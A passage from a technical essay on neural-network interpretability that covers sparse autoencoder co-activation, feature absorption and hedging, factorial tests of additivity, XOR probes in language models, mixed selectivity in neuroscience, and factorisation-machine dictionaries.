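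The effect of a shared cause is easiest to see in synthetic data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, generated documents from a hidden time of year, represented as an angle $\theta$ on a circle. Each month has its own angle $\theta_k$, and its word appears with probability

$$P(\text{month } k \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\beta\cos(\theta - \theta_k) + c\big)$$

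where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The words are drawn independently once the angle is known. With $\beta = 5$ and $c = -2$, and with the hidden angle always exactly at one of the twelve months, January and February appear together about twice as often as chance predicts, and January and July about 4% as often. For any fixed angle, every lift is 1. The months have no effect on one another.

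In a language model, two features might co-activate because an earlier feature, such as "is written in French", feeds both. If so, the association would disappear when the investigator counts co-activations separately for French and non-French text. This only tests causes the investigator has thought of, so an association that remains may still come from a shared cause they haven't tested.

### Overlapping encoder directions

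An SAE latent fires when the activation vector has a large enough component along the latent's row of the encoder matrix. If two rows point in similar directions, one feature can activate both latents. For example, if two rows of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a vector of length 2 that points along the first row has components of 2 and 1.6 along the two rows. Both latents then pass a threshold of 1.5, although only one feature is present.

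Comparing encoder rows identifies pairs of latents that may co-activate because of the encoder. A more direct check is to give the SAE each feature direction alone and then both together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) did this with synthetic vectors built from known features, comparing the latents that fired on a two-feature input with the union of those that fired on each feature alone. If both latents in a pair fire on a single feature, the encoder explains their co-activation. In a real model the true directions are unknown, so the test has to use estimates such as decoder columns.

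### Feature absorption

Training can also distort what a latent responds to. In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general feature stops firing on some of the cases it should cover, and the latents for those cases represent the general feature instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrated this with four features at right angles to each other and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, each latent matched one feature. The researchers then made one feature a child of another, so that it could fire only when its parent did. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of both features' directions.

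This arrangement lowers the penalty on active latents. An accurate SAE needs two latents, each with a value of 1, to represent parent and child together, for a total of 2. One latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the vector equally well with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Absorption can reverse the sign of a co-activation measure. In this experiment the parent fired on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, which gives the following counts per 1,000 inputs:

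| | Both | Parent alone | Child alone | Neither | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 50 | 200 | 0 | 750 | 4 |
| Latents | 0 | 200 | 50 | 750 | 0 |

The features co-occur as often as their frequencies allow, but their latents never fire together. A low co-activation score between latents is therefore not good evidence that the features occur separately.

The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar as the main latent's to a *linear probe* (a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors) for words starting with "s". But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts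 with s" direction.

Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the latent was carrying information about the first letter as well as the word. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

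### Feature hedging and composed latents

*Feature hedging* occurs when an SAE has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features at right angles. The latent matched the more frequent feature when the two were independent, but mixed in part of the other when they were correlated, because reconstructing both features badly gave a smaller total error than reconstructing one perfectly.

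Their hierarchical case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the parent is on alone for 20% of inputs and with its child for 5%. A latent pointing exactly along the parent misses the child completely, leaving an average squared error of 0.05. If the latent points at an angle $t$ from the parent towards the child, the amount it captures is

$$0.20\cos^2 t + 0.05(\cos t + \sin t)^2$$

This is largest at about $t = 13°$, where the error falls to 0.038. The child's component is then about a quarter of the parent's, as the researchers observed in the trained SAE. With negatively correlated features, the latent had a negative component instead.

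Hedging could make latents co-activate even when their main features are unrelated. If two latents each include part of the same missing feature, text with that feature may activate both. To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to existing SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still exceeded the random baseline at 65,536, the largest size tested.

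Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so no width avoids both. Training SAEs of several widths is still a useful check, because an association that appears at only one width probably reflects the SAE more than the network. Hedging affects both a latent's encoder and its decoder, whereas absorption changes when the parent latent fires but leaves its decoder direction intact.

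An SAE may also learn *composed latents*, which stand for combinations of features even when the network stores the parts separately. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents can describe every input, with two active each time. With nine latents, the SAE can give each combination its own latent and activate only one, which the sparsity penalty favours. Clarke and colleagues cite experiments on toy models in which SAEs learned such combinations instead of the parts. The SAE then has no separate latents for "red" and "square", so counting pairs of latents cannot show how often red and square occur together. Where the separate directions are known, the investigator can check whether the composed latent's direction is their sum.

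*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that its method for training a dictionary recovers the true features if several conditions hold. One condition limits how often features co-occur. For every pair of features, the share of one feature's inputs on which the other is also on must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

In experiments with 256 synthetic features, where this limit is 0.0625, recovery fell sharply as the share approached it. The share is 0.8 for $a$ and $b$ in the first count table. It is 1 for any child feature and its parent, so no hierarchy satisfies the condition, and natural language has many hierarchies. The proof applies to a simplified version of one algorithm with random feature directions, so other SAEs may still recover features at higher shares.

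### Similar directions can record co-occurrence

Co-occurrence also affects how a network arranges its features, which matters because researchers sometimes take similar directions as a sign that features work together. Prieto and colleagues studied this in autoencoders for which they knew every feature. They divided Wikipedia text into about 1.6 million training samples and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. Every word is then an on/off feature $f_i$. The autoencoder compresses these 10,000 values into a much shorter vector $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$, and reconstructs each word from it:

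$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term comes from the word itself. The sum is interference from the other words present, each contributing in proportion to the dot product of its direction with $w_i$. In the usual account of superposition, this sum is noise, and the best arrangement of directions keeps the dot products small so that the ReLU and a negative $b_i$ can remove the remaining interference.

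With correlated words, the interference can help instead. "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so giving the two words similar directions pushes the reconstruction of "Christmas" towards 1 when both are present. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it at only about 0.2. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. The reconstruction of "Beatles" depended on context even more, and was almost zero when the word appeared alone.

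The arrangement also reduces the sum of the squared weights. This sum is about $d$ when each of $d$ words has its own direction of length 1, but only $m$ when all the words are projected onto the $m$ main directions of variation. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours shared directions, as does using a vector with few dimensions.

The months formed a circle in the learned directions. The word counts had the same structure, since "January" appears with "December" and "February" more often than with "August". A linear decoder recovered the month words with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles. In a model with an 800-dimensional vector, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a non-linear one (with an $R^2$ of 0.5 as the cutoff).

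The network can give two words similar directions without combining them non-linearly. The vector $h$ is a sum by construction, so the interaction contrast between "December" and "Christmas" in $h$ is exactly zero, however similar their directions are. The training target contains only single words, so training does not reward combining them. Only the reconstruction, which comes after the ReLU, can contain an interaction. Similar directions can therefore reflect which features occur together, and are not enough on their own to show that the network computes anything from the pair.

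Language models show a similar link between co-occurrence and direction. Li and colleagues grouped the latents of a Gemma 2 2B SAE by how often they fired in the same block of text, and separately by how similar their decoder directions were. The two groupings agreed far more than they did with shuffled labels. For example, latents for mathematics and code clustered together in both. Co-occurrence could cause this pattern, as it does in the word autoencoders, although distortions from the SAE may contribute.

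Inferring co-occurrence from direction is no more reliable. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to add numbers in modular arithmetic and to give the compass direction from one city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no inputs were correlated, yet the numbers formed a circle and the cities formed a map. These shapes came from values the task required, such as coordinates. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Superposition* that features that almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, can also share dimensions just to save space. Comparing the geometry with the count tables helps distinguish these cases.

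### What co-activation graphs show

Researchers often turn pairwise scores into a graph, with latents as nodes and links between high-scoring pairs, and then look for clusters. Clarke and colleagues linked latents by their Jaccard scores and dropped the weaker links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

Some of these clusters help interpret latents. One in Gemma 2 2B has latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". Mixtures of the last two corresponded to phrases from "many of" to "almost all of", depending on which latent was stronger. In GPT-2 Small, latents for different uses of "how" fired together when the meaning was ambiguous. Two latents can therefore be co-active because the text has an intermediate value on some scale, or because the model has not resolved which of two readings applies, rather than because the text contains two separate things.

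In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) went further and intervened on the groups they found. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as a request for the capital of China, and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After dropping latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a candidate module. Some modules seemed to represent a concept, such as China, and others a relation, such as "capital city".

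The links are weak evidence on their own. If two latents each fire on only one token of a prompt, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever they represent. The residual stream also carries information from one layer to the next, so latents in neighbouring layers may detect the same feature. When the researchers removed each module in turn, usually only two or three per prompt had a marked effect on the model's prediction, so high correlation was not enough to identify the modules that mattered.

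The evidence for causation comes from these removals and from an experiment that swapped modules. Weakening the module for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer as if the prompt had asked about Nigeria. Across ten countries and three kinds of fact, swapping the country module gave the intended answer 96% of the time, swapping the relation module 93%, and swapping both 90%. Swapping both modules was less reliable for translating words (64%) and for transforming verbs (19%).

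Acting on a whole module also worked better than acting on only its most influential latent, which succeeded 83% of the time for countries and 75% for double swaps. This supports using groups, but it doesn't show that co-activation is the best way to choose them, because the comparison didn't include groups of the same size chosen by another method. The researchers also selected and combined some modules by hand, partly based on what happened when they removed them.

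The double swaps do not show how a concept and a relation combine. A swap counts as a success when the intended answer ranks first, which can happen whether the two modules' effects add or interact. Distinguishing these cases would require an interaction contrast on a single readout, such as the logit of one answer.

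## Testing whether activations add

An investigator can test whether the network adds the effects of "star" and "coffee" by producing all four cases and comparing the activation vectors. Counting can't show this. Neuroscientists have run the same kind of test on single neurons, and some of the difficulties they met also apply to language models.

### Building the four cases

An experiment is *factorial* when it covers every combination of its factors. The earlier comparison of yellow and red shovels and buckets is factorial, with colour and object as its factors. The investigator needs to test the four phrases in many sentence frames, such as "The child left the ___ on the beach". Using several colours and objects also helps, since a result from one set of words may not hold for colours and objects in general.

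The activation vector needs to be read at a position where it can depend on both words, such as the noun or the full stop that ends the sentence. Most language models process text from left to right, so the vector at "yellow" can't depend on the noun that follows, and its contrast is zero whatever the network does at later positions. Choosing alternatives with the same number of tokens keeps the reading position the same in all four versions.

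The result also depends on whether we take the vector before or after normalisation. Suppose the vector is (10, 0, 0) with neither feature present, $a$ adds 3 to the second entry and $b$ adds 4 to the third. The two effects add exactly. If we divide each vector by its length, the effects no longer add exactly, and the contrast is about 9% as long as the average effect of $a$.

Once the investigator has averaged the vectors in each cell, the contrast is the same sum as for a single number, taken entry by entry. Here are invented averages with three entries:

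| | Bucket | Shovel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 6, 1) |
| Yellow | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 6, 3) |

The contrast is (0, 0, 2), so only the third entry is non-additive. The average effect of changing red to yellow is (3, 0, 1), and that of changing bucket to shovel is (0, 4, 2). The contrast is 63% as long as the colour effect and 45% as long as the object effect. But it accounts for only 3% of the variance among the four averages, because the best additive fit misses each average by a quarter of the contrast. Reporting only one of these figures can make the same interaction look large or negligible.

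### Finding the noise floor

Even if the network were perfectly additive, the measured contrast would not be exactly zero, because the sentences differ in other ways. In a long vector, many small errors add up to a large one. If each of $d$ entries varies within a cell with standard deviation $\sigma$, and cell $i$ contains $n_i$ independent prompts, the error in the contrast has a typical length of

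$$\sigma\sqrt{d \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}}$$

For Llama 2 13B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 entries, sampling error alone gives the contrast a length of about $9\sigma$ with 250 prompts per cell. An investigator who didn't know this could easily mistake such a contrast for an interaction. Using the same frames in all four cells reduces the error, since anything a frame adds equally to its four versions cancels.

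One way to separate signal from noise is to split the frames into two halves and compute the contrast in each. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so on average the dot product of the two contrasts equals the squared length of the true contrast. If the dot product is close to zero, the measured length was mostly noise.

A permutation test does a similar job. For each frame, the investigator swaps the "yellow" and "red" labels with probability one half, which reverses the sign of that frame's contrast but leaves its length unchanged, and then averages the contrasts over frames. Repeating this a thousand times shows how long the average contrast tends to be when the sign of each frame's contrast is random. Shuffling labels freely among all four cells would be a worse test, because it would mix the colour and object effects into the noise.

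I expect almost any pair of features in a transformer to pass these tests given enough prompts, because normalisation alone produces some interaction. The size and consistency of the contrast are therefore more informative than its statistical significance. If the contrast points in a different direction for every combination of colour and object, the network may be storing facts about particular phrases rather than applying a general rule for combining colours with objects.

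### Comparing regressions

The same test can take the form of two regressions, which is convenient when there are more than two colours and objects or when the features are graded:

$$h = c + a\,\alpha + b\,\beta + \varepsilon$$

$$h = c + a\,\alpha + b\,\beta + ab\,I + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $I$ are vectors to estimate and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The models are *nested*, meaning that setting $I$ to zero in the larger model gives the additive one. Adding a term can never make the fit to the training data worse, so the comparison has to use sentences that neither model was fitted to. If the product term reduces the error on those sentences, the interaction is repeatable.

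With 20 colours and 30 objects, the additive model has 49 free vectors and the full interaction model has 600, one for each phrase. The additive model can also predict a phrase missing from the fitted data if its colour and object each appear there in other phrases, whereas the full interaction model needs examples of every phrase. To compare the two, an investigator therefore has to hold out sentences rather than phrases. It also helps to measure how well the average vector for a phrase in one half of the sentences predicts the vectors in the other half, since neither regression is likely to do much better than that.

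*Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls a regression from features to activations an *encoding probe*, in contrast to the usual *decoding probe*, which predicts a feature from the activations. Decoding accuracy is a poor guide to how much each feature contributes. In wav2vec2-base, a speech model, a decoding probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. This doesn't show that the speaker accounts for more of the activation vector, since a small but consistent difference can be easy to decode. The additive test should therefore measure how much of the activations the features explain.

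### Why ordinary text is a poor test

It is tempting to skip the prompt writing and run the regressions on whatever text is available. Suppose the truth is $y = 2a + 3b + 4ab$ with no noise, and compare a balanced experiment with text that has the first table of counts from the discussion of co-activation (880 tokens with neither feature, 20 with each alone and 80 with both):

| | Neither | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Both | Variance left |
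| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | |
| Additive fit, 250 per cell | −1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Additive fit, ordinary text | −0.04 | 3.76 | 4.76 | 8.56 | 2.3% |

The function is the same, but the additive model looks about four times better on ordinary text because it overstates each feature's separate effect. It predicts 3.76 for $a$ alone, almost twice the true value, but this error barely affects its overall fit because it shows up on only 20 tokens in 1,000. Noise makes the interaction even harder to detect. If the readout also has noise with a standard deviation of 5, the product term explains 2.8% of the total variance in the balanced experiment and 0.5% in ordinary text, where it would be easy to dismiss.

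The contrast itself does not have this bias, since it compares the cell averages directly, but ordinary text makes it imprecise. Its standard error for one readout is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{11}} + \frac{1}{n_{10}} + \frac{1}{n_{01}} + \frac{1}{n_{00}}}$$

which comes to $0.34\sigma$ for ordinary text and $0.13\sigma$ for the balanced experiment. Ordinary text would need about 7,100 tokens to match 1,000 balanced ones. The two cells with 20 tokens contribute 88% of the error variance, so collecting more text with neither feature would hardly help. Nor would discarding tokens until every cell has 20, which raises the standard error to $0.45\sigma$. The efficient remedy is to write more prompts for the rare cells.

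Ordinary text also differs between cells in ways unrelated to the two features. *Beyond Decodability* gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical category but may be relying on the identity of individual words. An interaction term can mislead in the same way. If the tokens with both "star" and "coffee" are mostly about one company, the term may pick up everything else that is typical of text about that company. Matched prompts avoid much of this, but they may be so artificial that the features don't activate as they would in real text. Researchers can guard against this by checking that each feature is active in the two cells where it should be and inactive in the other two.

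### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists use the same factorial logic to classify single neurons. A neuron that responds to more than one variable has *mixed selectivity*. This selectivity is linear if the effects of the variables add and non-linear if they interact. Researchers usually use a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test whether a neuron's average firing rate differs across the levels of each variable and whether the variables interact. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* points out that a significant interaction can take many forms, including the "grandmother cell", which responds to a single combination of properties and to none of them separately.

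The terms vary between papers. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* uses "mixed selectivity" only for the non-linear kind, on the grounds that the linear kind does not guarantee the same advantages.

The main advantage of non-linear integration is that later neurons can compute more from the same signals. Suppose a readout takes a weighted sum of a population's activity and fires when the sum passes a threshold. If the population encodes two on/off variables additively, the readout can produce 14 of their 16 possible yes/no functions, all except XOR and its opposite. With three variables it can produce 104 of 256, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536. If the population also contains enough different interactions between the variables, the same readout can produce every function.

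Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning and memory. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects and were tested by either recognition or recall. Many neurons responded to disorderly mixtures of the objects, their order and the type of test. The researchers could still decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it.

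They also estimated the *dimensionality* of the population's responses, the number of independent directions in which the average responses to the task conditions vary. For two on/off variables, additive responses have at most two dimensions, and an interaction can add a third. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made mistakes. This suggests that the interactions helped the monkeys do the task, although something else, such as inattention, could have caused both the mistakes and the collapse.

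Later work has not always found as much non-linear selectivity. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, trained two monkeys to compare the locations of two dots shown three seconds apart. The monkeys had to keep their gaze still if the locations matched and look at the second dot if they didn't. The two factors were the dot's location and whether it came first or second. A neuron counted as non-linear if its preference among locations depended on the order.

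Only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%) had a significant interaction. The researchers tested at the 5% level, so about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons would reach significance even if none had an interaction. The prefrontal count is clearly above chance, and the parietal count is about at chance. The difference between the areas remained when the researchers drew samples matched for how many neurons responded to location or order at all (8.6% against 6.6% in one such comparison).

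Dang and colleagues also found no appreciable difference between correct and error trials in the interactions, unlike Rigotti and colleagues. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Rigotti and colleagues measured the dimensionality of a whole population in a task with many conditions, while Dang and colleagues measured the strength of the interaction in individual neurons in a simpler task. Single-neuron tests also miss small interactions, because each neuron is noisy and some had only a handful of trials per condition. A thousand neurons could each show no significant interaction alone but a clear one when analysed together.

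Someone who studies a language model one latent at a time could make the same mistake. Rerunning a prompt gives the same activations, so the noise comes only from differences between prompts. But an interaction spread thinly over many latents may still be easier to detect in the whole activation vector.

### What an XOR probe tests

The two functions that an additive population can't support suggest another test. Train a linear probe to detect $a$ XOR $b$, which is true when exactly one of the features is on. The probe gives each activation vector a score, $s = w \cdot h$, and answers "yes" when the score is above a threshold $\theta$. To be right in all four cells, it needs

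$$s(1,0) > \theta, \quad s(0,1) > \theta, \quad s(0,0) < \theta, \quad s(1,1) < \theta$$

Adding these up gives $s(1,1) + s(0,0) < s(1,0) + s(0,1)$, so the contrast of the score is negative. The score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its contrast is $w \cdot I$, where $I$ is the contrast of the vectors. Therefore, if the probe succeeds, $I$ is not zero.

If the vectors add, a linear probe for XOR can get at most three of the four cells right, for example by predicting "yes" whenever either feature is on. Its accuracy is at most 75% when the cells are the same size and the remaining variation is similar in each. When the cells are unequal, a probe needs higher accuracy to show that the vectors don't add. In the ordinary text above, XOR is true for only 40 tokens in 1,000, so always predicting "no" is 96% accurate, and the best linear probe reaches 98% even if the vectors add.

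The XOR probe detects interactions well but measures their size poorly. A probe can be perfect even when the interaction is tiny, if there is little other variation along the contrast. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network stores XOR as such. Since XOR equals $a + b - 2ab$, the probe can also read it from a network that stores $a$, $b$ and their AND in separate directions.

### XOR in language models

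Marks observed in 2024 that directions for reading XORs are common in language models, which *Compressed Computation* (2025) later tried to explain. Marks's main experiment used Llama 2 13B and 3,000 statements about where cities are, half of them negated, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement therefore had three on/off features: the speaker, whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. Marks trained probes on the layer 14 activation vector at the final full stop and tested them on a held-out fifth of the statements.

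The held-out statements are essential. Each vector had 5,120 entries and there were only 2,400 training statements, so a linear probe could probably have fitted any labels on the training set.

The probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the one for speaker XOR negation. Similar tests with other texts and features gave the same result, for example with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" at the end of a randomly generated text. Attempts on other models were less successful:

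| Model | Features | Accuracy on XOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | Speaker and negation | Perfect or nearly so |
| Llama 2 13B with shuffled weights | Speaker and negation | No better than 75% |
| An unnamed company's internal model | Speaker and sentiment of a product review | At most about 75% |
| Pythia-70M | Not specified | Above 75% only at the last layer, at one stage of training |

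The internal model is a useful counterexample, because probes for the speaker and the sentiment each exceeded 90%, but the XOR of the two features apparently wasn't readable. However, the tester described this result as preliminary, and the setting wasn't quite comparable.

In another experiment, Marks subtracted the average vector of the negated statements from each negated statement's vector, and did the same for the statements without negation. A linear probe could then no longer detect negation, but it could still detect speaker XOR negation. We should expect this if there is an interaction, because the subtraction removes the average effect of negation without changing the contrast between the four cells.

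### Useful computation or by-product

A model would have good reason to compute some XORs. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth, so truth XOR negation indicates whether the city really is in the country named. Something similar holds when a text asks a question and then answers "yes" or "no". The surprising cases are XORs like speaker XOR negation, which have no obvious use in predicting the next word.

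These XORs may be accidental by-products of a large non-linear network. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights of Llama 2 13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the general statistics of its weights. The speaker and negation were still readable but their XOR was not, so the architecture alone isn't enough to make XOR readable. But in another researcher's simulation, which passed vectors through ten random ReLU layers, XOR became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, though not when it contained one. Trained language models often store the same information in several places, so their XORs could still be accidental.

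Marks considered a different kind of by-product the most likely explanation. A trained model computes many useful features, and some of them will be slightly more active when $a$ and $b$ are both on than the sum of the separate effects of $a$ and $b$. A probe can add up these small signals to estimate the AND well, and then use that estimate to get XOR. But Marks also thought it would be odd for this to give nearly perfect accuracy with such arbitrary features.

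A related suggestion is that features interfere with each other while the model computes them. Suppose one attention head carries information about both $a$ and $b$. Its attention weights sum to one, so attending more to the token for one feature leaves less attention for the token for the other. The vector for $a$ then changes slightly whenever $b$ is on, which is an interaction even though no part of the network has the function of computing one. Alternatively, the model might compute many combinations of features and use only a few, because information about which ones it will need isn't available early on. The probing results don't distinguish between these explanations.

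*Compressed Computation* offers a worked example from a small network trained to compute the AND of pairs of inputs. The neurons fall into a few classes, and the total outputs of these classes ($A$, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$) are enough to read out either an input or an XOR:

$$v_1 \sim 4A - 4B_1 + \tfrac{8}{3}B_2 - \tfrac{8}{3}C$$

$$v_1 \oplus v_2 \sim \tfrac{20}{3}B_1 + \tfrac{20}{3}B_2 - \tfrac{40}{3}C$$

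Training the network to compute the ANDs also made XOR readable by a probe. But XOR is harder to read than the input because it takes larger weights. The squared weights sum to about 267 for XOR and 46 for the input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will tend to read the input when both fit the data.

This helps with a puzzle Marks raised about why probes often transfer to new kinds of text in practice. Suppose we train a probe for $a$ using only text in which $b$ is off. In that text, $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$ always have the same value, so the probe will learn a mixture of the two directions. When $b$ is on, they have opposite values, so the probe should fail.

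How much the probe's accuracy drops when $b$ is on depends on the strength of the XOR component. Suppose this component is $r$ times as strong as the component for $a$, their directions are at right angles, and the probe points along the difference between the two class averages. The gap between the classes is then proportional to $1 + r^2$ on the training text and $1 - r^2$ when $b$ is on. At $r = 1$ the gap vanishes and the probe is at chance. At $r = 0.3$ the gap shrinks only from 1.09 to 0.91, which might have no visible effect on accuracy.

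Marks's data fit this explanation fairly well. Negation and the speaker lay along the first and third largest directions of variation in the activations, whereas their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but a probe trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. The interaction between truth and negation may therefore be much larger than the one between truth and speaker. Checking for poor transfer is an easy way to find possible interactions, but it doesn't prove they exist, since an additive shift along the probe's direction could also push the scores past the threshold.

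### Readable features that the model does not use

Even a large and repeatable interaction in the activations may have no effect on what the model does next. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested how well the features that can be read from activations match those that affect behaviour, using a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It broke the probe's direction down into SAE latents and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to each one. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top latents, and the correlation between them was 0.10.

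They then removed sets of latents of equal size and checked that the model's text stayed coherent. Removing latents that were high in both rankings changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing those that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. These latents were for truth, not XORs. But if most of what a truth probe reads has little effect on the model's answers, there is even less reason to assume the model uses an arbitrary combination like speaker XOR negation.

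### Adding an adjective to a noun

Another way to test addition is to check which SAE latents fire, rather than compare the vectors themselves. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow", making its latents roughly the union of those for its parts.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tested SAEs on synthetic vectors, each a sum of known features, and showed that the latents for two features together can closely match the union of the latents for each. With up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the overlap between these two sets was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, the overlap was poor for SAEs with far too few latents and became high once they were wide enough. So if the two sets don't match in a wide SAE, the use of an SAE isn't enough to explain the mismatch.

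The researchers then put 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a ___.", first alone and then after one to five adjectives. Usually, between 20% and 60% of the latents that fired on the noun alone stopped firing on it when it followed adjectives. This share grew with the number of adjectives and was often larger in later layers, where a single adjective stopped about half of the noun's latents from firing. The pattern was broadly similar in models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

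Information can survive the loss of a latent. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents were detectable in an earlier layer, usually on the noun. At the layer where they disappeared, most had a *pre-activation* (the value before the SAE's non-linear function) close to zero instead of strongly negative. The model seemed to have stopped writing that component rather than written something that cancelled it. In Mistral-7B, however, almost all the pre-activations were negative.

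Interference could explain some of the losses. SAE directions overlap, so adding one direction can push another latent below its threshold. To test this, the researchers added random combinations of latent directions to the noun's vector, scaled to the same length as that vector. With positive amounts of each direction, this silenced a similar share of latents in some layers. But in the Gemma models the effect was strongest in early and middle layers, whereas real adjectives had more effect in later ones. In the other models, positive and negative amounts both silenced many latents. The researchers concluded that interference may contribute but isn't enough to explain the losses. I find this fairly convincing, though combinations of up to 2,000 directions only crudely imitate one adjective.

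The evidence against absorption is weaker. If the losses occurred because a specific latent for "yellow shovel" took over from the general one for "shovel", we would expect fewer of them in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionary sizes at once to reduce absorption. The losses were similar. However, the Matryoshka SAEs were all trained on Gemma models and the others were not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAE type. Training both types on the same model would be a better test.

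Some SAEs can't pass the union test. A top-$k$ SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active, say 32. If "yellow" and "shovel" each had 32 latents with none in common, their union would have 64, and at least half would have to be off. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small were of this type, so we can infer little about the model from their losses. Those for Gemma allow the number of active latents to vary.

A more basic problem with using lost latents as evidence against addition is that a latent can turn off even when the activation vectors add exactly. This happens, for example, if a latent fires when its pre-activation is above zero, "shovel" gives it 0.3, and "yellow" always subtracts 0.4. The experiment also has only two of the four cells, the noun with and without its adjective. Adding the adjective moves the noun to a later position and puts it after "yellow" instead of "a", so latents that respond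 to a noun directly after an article may turn off. The first adjective caused the largest loss, which fits this explanation.

An investigator could avoid both problems by using the four shovel and bucket phrases, in which every noun follows an adjective, and computing the contrast of each latent's pre-activation. The pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries plus a constant, so if the vectors add, its contrast is zero even for latents that switch off.

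## Fitting dictionaries that contain products

A comparison of four cases tests one pair of features at a time, and the investigator has to choose the pair. Another approach is to add products to an SAE's decoder, train it on ordinary text and look at which products it uses. With two latents $z_1$ and $z_2$, the reconstruction is then

$$\hat h = c + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_1 z_2\, d_{12}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the usual decoder directions and $d_{12}$ is a direction for the pair. If star and coffee together yield something that neither yields alone, $d_{12}$ can represent it without a separate latent for Starbucks. Trained decoders do use such products. It is harder to tell whether the products describe the network or make up for faults in the SAE.

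### Giving every pair a weight

An SAE with 50,000 latents has about 1.25 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own direction. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, solved a similar problem for systems that recommend films. A factorisation machine gives each input $f_i$ a short list of numbers $v_i$, and the weight for a pair is the dot product of the two lists:

$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, f_i f_j$$

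In Rendle's example, Alice has never rated *Star Trek*, so the data contain no direct evidence about that pair. But Bob's ratings suggest similar lists for *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, and Alice has rated *Star Wars*, so the machine can still estimate how she would rate *Star Trek*. Likewise, in a dictionary, the weight for two latents that rarely fire together is mostly extrapolated from other pairs.

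Rendle also showed how to compute the sum without going through the pairs. Suppose each list has only one number. Squaring the total gives each latent's own square once and each pair twice:

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} v_i v_j f_i f_j$$

Subtracting the squares and halving leaves the pairs:

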